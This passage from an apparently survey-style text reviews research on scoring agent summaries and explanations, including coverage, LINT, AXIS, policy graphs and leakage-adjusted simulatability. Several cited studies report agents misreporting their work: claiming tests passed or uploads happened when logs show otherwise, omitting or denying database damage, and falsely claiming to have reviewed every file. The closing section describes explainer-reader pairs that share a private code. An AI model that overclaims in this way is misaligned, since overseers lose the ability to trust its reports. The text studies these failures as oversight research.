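The average was 0.20, which the researchers interpret as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log. But they had told the model not to pad its list, so a reader who correctly inferred one action from each of four claims about a 59-action session would score only $8/63$, or 0.13. The average is therefore good evidence that the summaries are short, but little evidence of how well they are written.

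Simple text rules could match fewer than half of the claims to the log, so a language model judged most of the rest. The model failed one validation check, in which the researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand and agreed with it on only 56 per cent. The model classed 67 per cent of the claims as supported by the log, while the researchers classed 36 per cent as supported. They therefore draw no conclusion about how often summaries contain false claims. They keep the coverage estimate because leniency in the model's judgements would raise it, not lower it. However, the limit of one action per claim lowers the estimate, so true coverage could be higher or lower than one in eleven.

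Some of the hand-checked claims were false. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only text searches of the test files. Another reported uploading its changes, but its log contained no upload.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). This follows partly from how they measured resemblance, by the longest sequence of action types that two records share. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any sequence that the summary shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the summary cannot resemble the plan more than it resembles the log. The measure can therefore show a drift towards the plan only when the agent departs from it.

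### Mentioning an action without explaining it

Coverage counts an action as soon as a summary mentions it, even if the reader learns almost nothing about it. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader can learn. They wrote 4,799 questions about what happened in 37 programming tasks, such as which attempts failed and which risks remained. A language model answered 52.0 per cent correctly from the agents' reports and 92.7 per cent from the full record. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6 per cent correctly, so they could have supplied most of the missing information.

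Two people examined a sample of the facts that readers could not recover from the reports. They estimated that the reports mentioned the matter in too little detail in 55 to 59 per cent of cases and did not mention it in 34 to 42 per cent. In one case, an agent had written two test scripts with different purposes, but its report mentioned only a test with a fake database program, so the reader could not identify the scripts or tell what each one did.

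In another experiment, merely mentioning a fact in the report did not help readers, but adding the evidence behind it raised their scores by 19 percentage points. Readers' accuracy also rose by 8 percentage points when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, so better reports need not be longer.

### Explaining an agent from its execution trace

If the agent's own summary leaves out too much, another system can write one from the execution trace, the full record of the agent's actions, the results it received and any reasoning it wrote down. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. It first turns the trace into a structured record, and then a language model writes an explanation from that record alone.

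The system begins by splitting the user's request into requirements. For example, an agent that has to find out which of two bridges opened first needs the opening year of each. At every step, the record contains the action, the results and three yes-or-no entries for each requirement:

- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own text, such as a written reflection, supports it
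- whether a result from outside, such as a web page, supports it

Each of the eight combinations has a label. If the agent answers before anything in the trace gives the second bridge's opening year, that requirement is labelled "ungrounded". If a web page has given the year but the agent keeps looking for it, the label is "missed external evidence". Every "yes" must point to a place in the trace, and fixed rules discard entries that do not point to suitable evidence. The labels do not show that the agent's answer is correct, since a web page can be wrong.

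To test the system's records, human annotators built their own from 32 traces of agents answering research questions. The score was the share of requirements, counted at every step, that a record represented exactly as the human one did. The system averaged 0.82, and a language model that filled in the same format from a single prompt averaged 0.06. One wrong entry or piece of cited evidence failed a requirement, so more than 6 per cent of what the model wrote could have been correct.

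An explanation can be faithful to the record but not to the trace, because the record may be wrong or incomplete. When the researchers generated explanations from the single-prompt records, human raters judged 90 per cent of them at least partly faithful to the record and 87 per cent at least partly faithful to the trace. The poor records mainly made the explanations less complete. The raters thought only 48 per cent contained all the essential information, compared with 94 per cent of the explanations based on the system's own records.

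Explanations that a language model wrote directly from the trace had the opposite weakness. Raters judged 73 per cent of them sufficiently complete, but 46 per cent unfaithful to the trace.

A model judge also rated the explanations and missed most of the omissions. Human raters found that 25 of 86 explanations lacked essential information, and the judge flagged only 9 of those 25. The judge and the human raters agreed on 79 per cent of the 86, mostly because both often gave good ratings. Of the explanations written directly from the trace, humans were satisfied overall with 22 per cent and the judge with 83 per cent.

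The judge did better at spotting unfaithful explanations when it could compare them with the system's structured record. It caught 14 of the 16 that humans judged unfaithful to the trace, but it also rejected about 20 that they accepted. Vineis and colleagues conclude that the record can replace the trace when checking the trace directly would take too many resources. The evidence comes from only 12 questions, and some of the explanations were easy to fault.

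### Questioning a simulator before explaining

A trace shows what happened, but it may not show which of many earlier events caused a particular action. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method that looks for the cause by simulating altered versions of the situation. A user asks about one vehicle's behaviour, such as why it changed lanes. A language model can then add a vehicle to a driving simulator, remove one, make one act differently, or look up what one was doing at a certain time. It drafts an explanation after each simulation, for up to ten rounds, and then writes a final one.

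The researchers tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios contain only sensible driving, two include another driver who behaves irrationally, and three have a vehicle hidden from view. In one of the sensible-driving scenarios, a car cuts in front of the vehicle in question and brakes to turn right, so the vehicle moves left to keep its speed. If the simulator removes the other car, the vehicle stays in its lane, which shows that the other car caused the move. An earlier version of the paper (2025) lists 22 user questions across the ten scenarios.

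Claude 3.5 acted as the reader. It rated how well it liked each explanation and how closely it matched an expert's, both from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to choose the vehicle's goal and its next action from four options each. Without any explanation, it chose the right goal 56 per cent of the time and the right action 53 per cent. The table compares each model's explanations without and with AXIS:

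| Explainer | Rated correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Rated correctness was higher with AXIS for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. The researchers reported the AXIS explanation from whichever round had the best combined ratings for preference and correctness, while the models without AXIS had only one attempt. They did not use the prediction scores to choose the round, so those scores are better evidence. With AXIS, goal prediction improved for four of the five models, but action prediction did not improve consistently. With 22 questions, a rise from 59 to 73 per cent means three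 more correct answers.

AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally. The language models seemed to assume that all drivers are rational, so they never simulated an irrational one, and their explanations mostly left out the irrational behaviour. AXIS's explanations can cover only the causes that the language model tests.

Covering more causes did not always help the reader. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned more causes and had the highest ratings for correctness, but the reader predicted actions less accurately from their explanations than from GPT-4.1's. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the extra detail confused the reader. The study included no human readers, who might react differently.

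### Which actions must a summary mention?

A summary that covered everything would be about as long as the log, so low coverage is not in itself a defect. People can also overlook important events in a complete account. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who saw a long display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

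Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs the summary for. One way to include this in the measure is to give each action $a$ a weight $w_a$ for its importance to that purpose:

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{a \in M} w_a}{\sum_{a \in L} w_a}.$$

In the date example, a developer deciding whether to accept the repair might need to know about the edit, the disabled test and the deleted folder. If these three actions have a weight of 1 and the others 0, summary C scores 0.33 and D scores 0.67. A researcher studying how the agent investigates bugs might want to know what it read and when it ran the tests (actions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7). With these five actions weighted 1 and the others 0, C scores 0.8 and D scores 0.2.

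Xu and colleagues chose their questions using a three-level scale of importance. The top level is for information whose absence could change the user's instructions or judgement, such as failures, assumptions, remaining risks and unexpected actions. The middle level is for information that helps to explain progress, and the lowest is for trivia. They had two language models label a sample of the questions as relevant or irrelevant to a supervisor's decisions. For the questions both models labelled relevant, readers answered 55 per cent correctly from the reports and 91 per cent from the full record. So the reports left out information that was relevant to a supervisor's decisions, at least in the models' judgement.

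Actions that are hard to undo belong in almost any summary, and they are rare enough to list. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 0.3 per cent of actions, or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

Agents often report serious damage. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined 739 trials in which an agent had damaged a database. The agent wrote a final report in 616 of them, and an automatic check found that 8.0 per cent of these reports missed or denied the change. The figure fell to 4.2 per cent after the researchers reread the flagged reports, but they did not reread the others, which may also contain errors. Agents more often wrote no report at all, usually because they had run out of turns.

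A summary may also need to mention what the agent did not do. Coverage does not measure these omissions, because skipped work never appears in the log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and report the scope of their review. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unopened. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not disclose the gap.

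For someone relying on a complete review, one sentence about the unread files would be more useful than a list of the files the agent had opened. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed 76.8 per cent, but their users knew the review was unfinished.

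## Can the quality of an explanation be turned into a score for the agent?

Some researchers have tried to score agents directly by how well a language model can explain them. The best-developed attempt concerns agents whose policies are computer programs. A learning algorithm can produce such a program instead of a neural network, and researchers often call these programs interpretable because people can read code. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 88 works that explain an agent through a readable policy, more than any other way of explaining policies. The readable policy is the agent's own in 54 of these works and a surrogate in the other 34.

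Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, objected that earlier papers had usually shown a few programs and asserted that they were interpretable. A program is not necessarily interpretable, since anyone can write out a neural network and its weights as a program. They proposed a score called LINT, short for "LLM-based interpretability".

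### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

LINT uses several instances of a language model, which was GPT-4 in their experiments. The explainer reads a program and describes it in ordinary language. Another instance, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to write the program again. The score is how similarly the two programs behave. For a set $\Pi$ of $n$ programs written in a language $G$,

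$$\text{LINT}(\Pi, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} B\big(\pi,\; \mathcal{L}_r(\mathcal{L}_e(\pi, G, C),\, G)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the explainer, $\mathcal{L}_r$ the reconstructor, $C$ a set of constraints on the explanation, and $B$ a measure of similar behaviour that runs from 0 to 1.

The constraints are meant to stop the explainer from dictating the program, for example by listing the weights of a neural network for the reconstructor to copy. The explanation must be high-level, without programming jargon or a line-by-line account, though it may include numbers. Another instance, the verifier, checks it for jargon and keywords, and if it finds any, the explainer has to try again. This check would not catch a private code written in everyday words.

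A language model's output varies from run to run, so the reconstructor writes five programs from each explanation, and only the one that behaves most like the original counts toward the score.

The main test used MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two players gather resources, train soldiers and fight. An algorithm that learns by playing against itself had written 20 policies in a small language made for the game. GPT-4 explained one ten-line policy in more than 200 words, including how many units of each type to train. The program rebuilt from this explanation no longer gave top priority to training workers, but it behaved the same as the original because early in the game the player lacks the resources or the means to produce anything else.

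### Results on obfuscated programs

Bashir and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with LINT, so they checked whether it fell when programs were harder to read. They began with ten C programs for familiar tasks, such as calculating factorials or playing tic-tac-toe. The hard-to-read versions were winning entries from a contest for obfuscated code. The plain programs all scored 1.0 and the obfuscated ones all scored 0.0. GPT-4 gave an uninformative explanation of an obfuscated program that lists the subsets of a set, describing items that switch from "normal" to "greater than normal".

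The researchers obfuscated the game policies by adding useless code. One snippet orders units to gather resources if they can gather but are not builders. Only builders can gather, so the order never applies. The researchers added 10 or 23 lines to each learned policy. They also tested ten policies that people had written in Java. They added more lines to these, 38 or 71, because GPT-4 is so good at Java that it was harder to confuse.

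| Policies | What was compared | Original program | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Actions | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Learned | Wins, draws and losses | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written | Actions | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written | Wins, draws and losses | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fell each time, as the researchers had predicted. Much of the game consists of workers gathering resources, whatever the strategy, so even unrelated policies choose many of the same actions. When the researchers replaced each rebuilt policy with a randomly chosen other policy from the same 20, the replacements matched the originals on 0.733 of actions. The programs rebuilt from explanations of the most obfuscated policies scored 0.732, so by this measure they were no closer to the originals than an unrelated policy would have been. They also matched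 fewer of the originals' wins, draws and losses than the random policies did (0.490 compared with 0.615).

LINT therefore needs a baseline for the same reason that a reader's accuracy does. Normalized simulatability gain suggests a correction:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{LINT} - 0.733}{1 - 0.733}.$$

This turns 0.945, 0.866 and 0.732 into 0.79, 0.50 and 0.00. The useless code seems to lower the score by less than a quarter on the original scale, but it lowers the corrected score to zero.

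The explanations of the original programs conveyed a lot. When GPT-4 had to write a good policy for the same map without an explanation, the best of its five attempts matched only 42 per cent of the original program's wins, draws and losses, compared with 84 per cent when it had the explanation.

Counting only the best of five attempts also raises the score. Suppose a reconstructor copies a policy perfectly in a quarter of its attempts and scores 0.7 in the rest. Its average is 0.775, but the expected score for the best of five is

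$$1 - 0.3 \times 0.75^5 \approx 0.93.$$

Someone who had only the explanation could not pick out the best attempt, because that requires comparing the attempts with the original. In a later preprint, *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis averaged the attempts' scores instead. For MicroRTS, the averages were 0.721 for the original programs, 0.646 with some useless code added and 0.578 with more. Even 0.721 is slightly below the earlier random-policy baseline of 0.733, but the comparison is only rough because the two studies sampled different policies.

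### Readable code and readable behaviour

The researchers designed the useless code to leave each policy's behaviour unchanged. Someone who played against a policy before and after the addition would see no difference. A measure $m$ of the behaviour itself must therefore give both versions the same value:

$$\pi_1(s) = \pi_2(s) \text{ for every situation } s \;\Rightarrow\; m(\pi_1) = m(\pi_2).$$

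A measure of behaviour should give the same score to policies that behave the same way, but LINT does not. It fell from 0.945 to 0.732 for policies whose behaviour had not changed, and it gave scores of 1.0 and 0.0 to C programs that solve the same problems. LINT measures how readable the program text is, at least to GPT-4, rather than how interpretable the behaviour is.

Mutation testing checks a set of tests by making small changes to a program and seeing whether the tests catch them. *claimcheck* (2026), a paper on software specifications, points out that testers must discard any edit that changes the program's text but not its behaviour, because it would corrupt the score. The evidence for LINT comes from this kind of edit.

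Robot A's one-line recharging rule would probably have a high LINT score. If an engineer padded the rule with 23 lines that never took effect, the score would probably fall, although people watching the robot would see no difference. If the engineer instead trained a neural network to recharge at 30 per cent, exactly as A does, the score would probably be close to zero, since Bashir and colleagues expect low scores for neural networks. LINT also can't show whether A's behaviour puzzles onlookers who can't see its battery gauge, because the explainer reads the code without observing the robot.

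LINT is still useful, because someone who has to check or edit a program needs readable text. Bashir and colleagues recommend the score as a guide for developers of algorithms that write policies, and it measures roughly the right thing for that purpose.

### Comparison with human readers

The later preprint compared LINT with the judgement of 93 people, recruited through two computing departments. Sixty of them read programs for MicroRTS. The other 33 read programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. They rated how interpretable each program was, from 1 to 5, and then picked the video that showed its behaviour. These are the results for Karel:

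| Task | LINT | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.932 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 0.626 | 4.03 | 69% |
| TopOff | 0.046 | 3.09 | 31% |
| Seeder | 0.016 | 2.53 | 66% |
| FourCorners | 0.012 | 2.94 | 56% |

LINT separated the two programs that people found clearest from the other three. But the scores for Seeder and FourCorners were close to zero, although more than half of the participants recognised what each program did. Some participants said the wrong videos for Seeder were easy to rule out, so its 66 per cent recognition rate may overstate their understanding.

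LINT's correlation with people's ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. Its correlation with their choice of video was 0.20 and 0.13, respectively. All four correlations were statistically significant, but they rest on only five Karel programs and four MicroRTS programs, and two of the MicroRTS programs were padded versions of the other two. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about how LINT would rank new programs.

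The explanation step helped. When GPT-4 rated the programs directly, its ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings for Karel (0.02) and a slightly negative one for MicroRTS (−0.16).

People rated the padded MicroRTS programs lower but were not significantly worse at recognising their behaviour. They also worked from the code, so the study tested whether LINT tracks how readable programs are to people. It did not test whether someone who only watched the agent could follow its behaviour.

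In both papers, Bashir and colleagues warn that the score measures clarity to a reader with a language model's knowledge. A policy that is clear to GPT-4 may not be clear to a beginner who wants to learn from the program, because GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games. A program may also get an unfairly low score if it depends on knowledge that the model lacks. They advise against training a system to raise its LINT score, because the explainer might then ignore the constraints.

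Other researchers use the same procedure to grade the language model instead. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had models describe pieces of code and then rewrite the code from the descriptions. On one set of programming problems, the share of rewritten programs that passed their tests ranged from 8.3 per cent for PaLM 2-S to 40.2 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Every model started from the same programs, so the differences came from the models.

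Allamanis and colleagues also subtracted a baseline in which the description was only an instruction to implement the code. The gain over this baseline was 30.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder but −0.2 for PaLM 2-S, whose descriptions did not help. They limited descriptions to 128 characters so that wordier models would not have an advantage. LINT has no such limit, so an explanation much longer than the program could include nearly every detail.

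*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) goes further and deliberately uses the errors language models make when they translate code into a description and back. The errors produce altered programs, which are used to test software. A LINT reconstruction may likewise fail because of the translation rather than the program.

More recent papers on programmatic policies still tend to base their claims of interpretability on the code itself. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), which Lelis co-wrote, says such policies are "intuitively" more interpretable than neural ones but gives no score. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable job-scheduling rules, points to conditions that a user can trace by hand and leaves human studies to future work.

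### Rebuilding a policy from its behaviour

A test of how readable an agent's behaviour is has to hide the agent's code. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), language models try to rebuild 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and a snake game. The model watches the hidden program play against various opponents. It can also write its own opponents to provoke a revealing response, much as the technician tested robot A by swapping its battery. After each of five rounds, it submits a program meant to behave like the hidden one.

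The researchers run both programs on the same situations from new games and measure how far apart their actions are. In poker, a bet of 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small error and folding as a large one. If $D_0$ is the average distance for a simple starter program and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest average the model reaches in any round, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}.$$

A score of 0 means the model did no better than the starter program. Across twelve models, average recovery ranged from 34 to 72 per cent. Useless code in the hidden program would not affect these scores, because the model never receives the code.

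If recovery measured a stable property of each policy, the same policies should be hard for different models to rebuild. The models largely agreed in poker, where the average rank correlation between them was 0.61. The correlation was 0.51 in the snake game, but only between 0.09 and 0.33 in the other three games. The researchers ran one model five times on each policy, and its results were also inconsistent across runs in those three games, so much of the disagreement may be noise that more runs would reduce. How well a policy played had almost no relation to how hard it was to rebuild.

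In one variant, which comes close to a version of LINT for behaviour, a language model summarised the games in words and the model under test had to work from the summary alone. GPT-5's average distance was 0.17, almost as good as the 0.16 it achieved when it watched the games without designing its own opponents. GPT-5.4-mini's distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35, which is no better than picking policies at random from the pool. The same behaviour was much easier for GPT-5 to recover from words than for GPT-5.4-mini.

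Without the summary, recovery does not show whether anyone can describe the policy in words. A model could copy a policy by writing hundreds of lines of code that no person could follow. Rahmani and colleagues also note that different programs can produce nearly the same behaviour, so a successful copy may work differently from the original.

### Distilling a policy into a simpler one

Another approach is to look for a simple policy that does the same job and measure how simple it is. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) train simpler students, including decision trees, weighted sums and very small neural networks, to imitate a trained neural network, the expert. In the method that worked best on most tasks, the student acts, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and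 the student trains again on the growing collection of examples.

They then rewrite each student as plain Python in which every calculation is a separate step, and take two measurements. The time the program needs to choose an action stands for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. The rewriting is essential. Before it, standard software functions hid most of the calculations, so large and small policies of the same type had nearly the same measurements.

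The measurements are quick enough to run on the study's roughly 40,000 student policies, whereas Kohler and colleagues consider language models too slow for experiments on that scale. But the two measurements, time and size, can rank policies differently. Decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks when judged by time, because each decision follows only one branch of the tree. However, a neural network can score better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The researchers compared their results with earlier user studies, which had mostly found trees easier to understand, but ran no user study of their own.

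Distillation removes one of LINT's problems, because the student learns from the expert's actions and would not be affected by useless code in the expert's program. However, Kohler and colleagues judge students by the reward they earn, not by how often they choose the expert's action. A student could earn as much as the expert by choosing different actions, so a small, successful student shows that the task has a simple solution, but not that the expert uses it.

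A score for the agent itself would have to require close imitation. One candidate is the size of the smallest student $\hat\pi$ that differs from the agent $\pi$ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of situations:

$$\text{size}_\varepsilon(\pi) = \min\big\{\text{bytes}(\hat\pi) : P\big(\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi(s)\big) \le \varepsilon\big\}.$$

Robot A would need a very small student, and robot B would probably need a much larger one. The result would still depend on the types of student allowed, the choice of $\varepsilon$ and the situations tested. A search might also miss the smallest student.

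A program's size and speed also don't measure how meaningful its steps are to a reader. One policy in the study drives a car out of a valley by calculating three weighted sums of the car's position and speed and taking the action with the largest sum. The program is short and fast, but a person could carry out every step without seeing what the actions are meant to achieve. Conversely, a program may need many steps to find the nearest enemy, although "attack the nearest enemy" is easy to understand. A score based on a verbal explanation can reflect this difference because it depends on whether the reader already has suitable concepts.

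### Policy graphs

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) also uses behaviour alone, but describes it in terms of goals. A person chooses the features that describe a situation, such as what the agent is holding. Each combination of features becomes a point in a graph, and the links record how often the agent took each action there and what happened next. The person also lists goals the agent might have, such as delivering soup.

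From the graph, the researchers calculate $I_d(s)$, the probability that an agent in state $s$ will go on to fulfil goal $d$. They say that the agent intends to pursue the goal only if this probability reaches a threshold $C$. If $P(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, then

$$\text{interpretability} = \sum_{s:\, I_d(s) \ge C} P(s), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_{s:\, I_d(s) \ge C} P(s)\, I_d(s)}{\sum_{s:\, I_d(s) \ge C} P(s)}.$$

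Interpretability in this sense is the share of time for which the graph gives a reason for what the agent is doing. Reliability is how often, when it does, the agent goes on to do what that reason implies.

Changing the threshold trades one for the other. Suppose robot B spends 20 per cent of its time in states where it will soon recharge with probability 0.9, 30 per cent where the probability is 0.6, and 50 per cent where it is 0.1.

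| Threshold | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The robot is the same in every row, so neither figure means much without the other and the threshold.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. With a threshold of 0.5, one trained agent had an identifiable intention 77 per cent of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91 per cent, which is its reliability. A random agent also had high reliability in one kitchen, but only in states where it spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time, so a score based on reliability alone would have made its behaviour look easy to explain.

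Unlike an average explanation score, the graph can also show when an agent's behaviour stops making sense. In one game, an agent had no identifiable intention between steps 200 and 280. Both pots held soup, and the agent was waiting for a plate that its partner did not pass. Near the end, it stood beside the serving area with soup in its hands and kept trying to interact with an onion on the counter. The researchers suspect that the agent had never encountered this situation in training.

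An agent may score low because the person who listed the goals left out ones that would explain its behaviour. In one kitchen, two agents could not reach the pots or the serving area, so the listed goals of cooking and serving explained none of their behaviour. A goal such as putting an onion on the counter might have explained much of it. Adding goals to the list can therefore raise the interpretability score without any change in the agent. The method also doesn't test people's understanding, so it assumes that they will understand the chosen features and find the stated goals helpful.

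Policy graphs also cannot answer counterfactual questions reliably, because they record only what happened in the situations the agent met. A graph of robot A that included the number of deliveries since the last charge but not the battery level could make the forty-delivery rule look highly reliable. A counterfactual test, such as the one with the fresh battery, would expose the mistake.

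## When does a high score say nothing about the agent?

An explanation's score is evidence about an agent only if it would have been lower for an agent that behaved differently or had different reasons. Some high scores fail this condition because they come from what the reader already knows, from words that reveal the answer, from a code that only the explainer and the reader share, or from a method that would produce a convincing explanation of anything.

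### Readers who do not need the explanation

A reader who knows the task can often predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it will take the sensible action. General knowledge raised the scores of explanations of diabetes classifiers in this way. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much language models rely on this shortcut when they act as readers.

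The readers had to predict text classifiers' answers. One classifier labels the subject of a short biography as a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. In the full version of the test, the reader studies 20 texts with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicts its answers to 20 new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a reader who always gives the true answer scores 0.5.

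Readers who saw only the names of the possible answers, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 at predicting the classifier's answers on several datasets. Half of the classifier's answers were correct, so even a reader who matched all of those would also have to match 40 per cent of its mistakes to score 0.7, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. These readers knew nothing about the classifier, so they probably made the same mistakes because the texts themselves were ambiguous or misleading. On film reviews, where the true answer is usually obvious, such readers gave the true answer more than 90 per cent of the time but matched the classifier in only about half of the cases.

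Adding explanations changed little. For three of the four reader models, lists of the concepts behind the classifier's answers generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. The quality of the explanations hardly mattered either. For the medical biographies, one method described "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that a person is not a dentist. Readers averaged 0.712 with both. Across all the datasets, the first method scored higher, but by less than two percentage points.

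Such small gains could mean that the explanations contain little the readers did not already know, or that the readers ignore them. Poché and colleagues suspect that readers often ignore them, because answering the question directly is easier than working out how the classifier behaves. Telling readers to reproduce the classifier's answers even when they disagreed generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge helps less. The readers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

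A no-explanation baseline shows whether readers need the explanation to predict what the agent does. If they do about as well without it, the baseline cannot distinguish a useless explanation from one they ignored. To check whether readers use the explanation, researchers can give them one for a different case and see whether their predictions change. They can also choose tests in which the agent does something unexpected.

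### Explanations that give away the answer

Researchers can stop readers from solving the task themselves by hiding what the answers mean. In another version of their test, Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so readers had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations.

They then added a baseline in which each explanation only names the class. The explanation of Class_0, for instance, might be just "surgeon", which reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. When the class names were visible, this baseline was no better than giving no explanation (a difference of 0.002). When the names were hidden, it beat every real explanation method, scoring 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation. Readers could use it to translate the labels and then solve the task from general knowledge. Deleting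 the class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, since a synonym or a description can also reveal the class.

More often, an explanation gives away the very action it explains, as when a chess program writes that it moved its king to e6. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that corrects for this. Their reader predicts a model's answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, it counts as leaking. For each question $i$, let

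$$g_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct with both}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct with the question alone}],$$

which is 1 if the explanation helped, −1 if it misled the reader and 0 if it made no difference. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) averages $g_i$ separately over the $n_1$ leaking and the $n_0$ non-leaking explanations, and gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\text{leaking}} g_i + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{not leaking}} g_i\right).$$

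Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the reader's accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary simulatability gain is $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 10 = 17$ points. The LAS is only $(20 - 10)/2 = 5$ points, because it gives the 10 harmful explanations the same total weight as the 90 that leak.

The correction can reverse a ranking. These are the results for multiple-choice questions that require common sense:

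| Source of the explanations | Reader's accuracy | LAS (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model that argues for every option, then chooses one | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Model that writes an explanation, then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Model that answers, then justifies its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model that explains without seeing its own answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

Readers were most accurate when they had explanations from the model that justified an answer it had already chosen. But about 86 per cent of those explanations leaked, and the model's LAS was indistinguishable from zero. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have ranked its explanations above those written by people.

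The correction has weaknesses. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, about 97 per cent of human explanations leaked the answer, so the remaining 3 per cent determined half of the score. Whether an explanation leaks also depends on the reader. When the researchers read 600 cases, they could infer the answer from the explanation alone in 428, but the model they normally used as a reader had failed to do so in 87 of those.

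Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a fault in itself. If robot A reports that it is going to the charger because its battery is at 25 per cent and it always recharges below 30, the explanation reveals the action but also states the true rule. "I am going to the charger because that is the best thing to do now" reveals the action equally well without stating the rule. People may still rate such explanations highly. Among the measures the researchers compared, the best predictor of people's ratings was whether a reader could guess the answer from the explanation alone.

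Testing the reader on counterfactuals reduces this kind of leakage but does not eliminate it. In the test with hidden labels, the explanations still revealed what the labels meant, even though they accompanied different texts from those in the final test.

### Explainers and readers that share a code

Developers sometimes train an explainer and a reader together, rewarding both when the reader succeeds. The pair can then score highly even if the explainer's words don't have their ordinary meanings.

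Let $E(s)$ be the message that explainer $E$ produces about an agent's behaviour $s$, and let $R(m, x)$ be what reader $R$ predicts for situation $x$ after receiving message $m$. Now choose any rule $\sigma$ that exchanges messages one for one, so that no two messages become the same. Build a new explainer that applies the rule and a new reader that undoes it:

$$E'(s) = \sigma(E(s)), \qquad R'(m, x) = R(\sigma^{-1}(m), x).$$

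The new pair then makes exactly the same predictions as the old one:

$$R'(E'(s), x) = R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(E(s))), x\big) = R(E(s), x).$$

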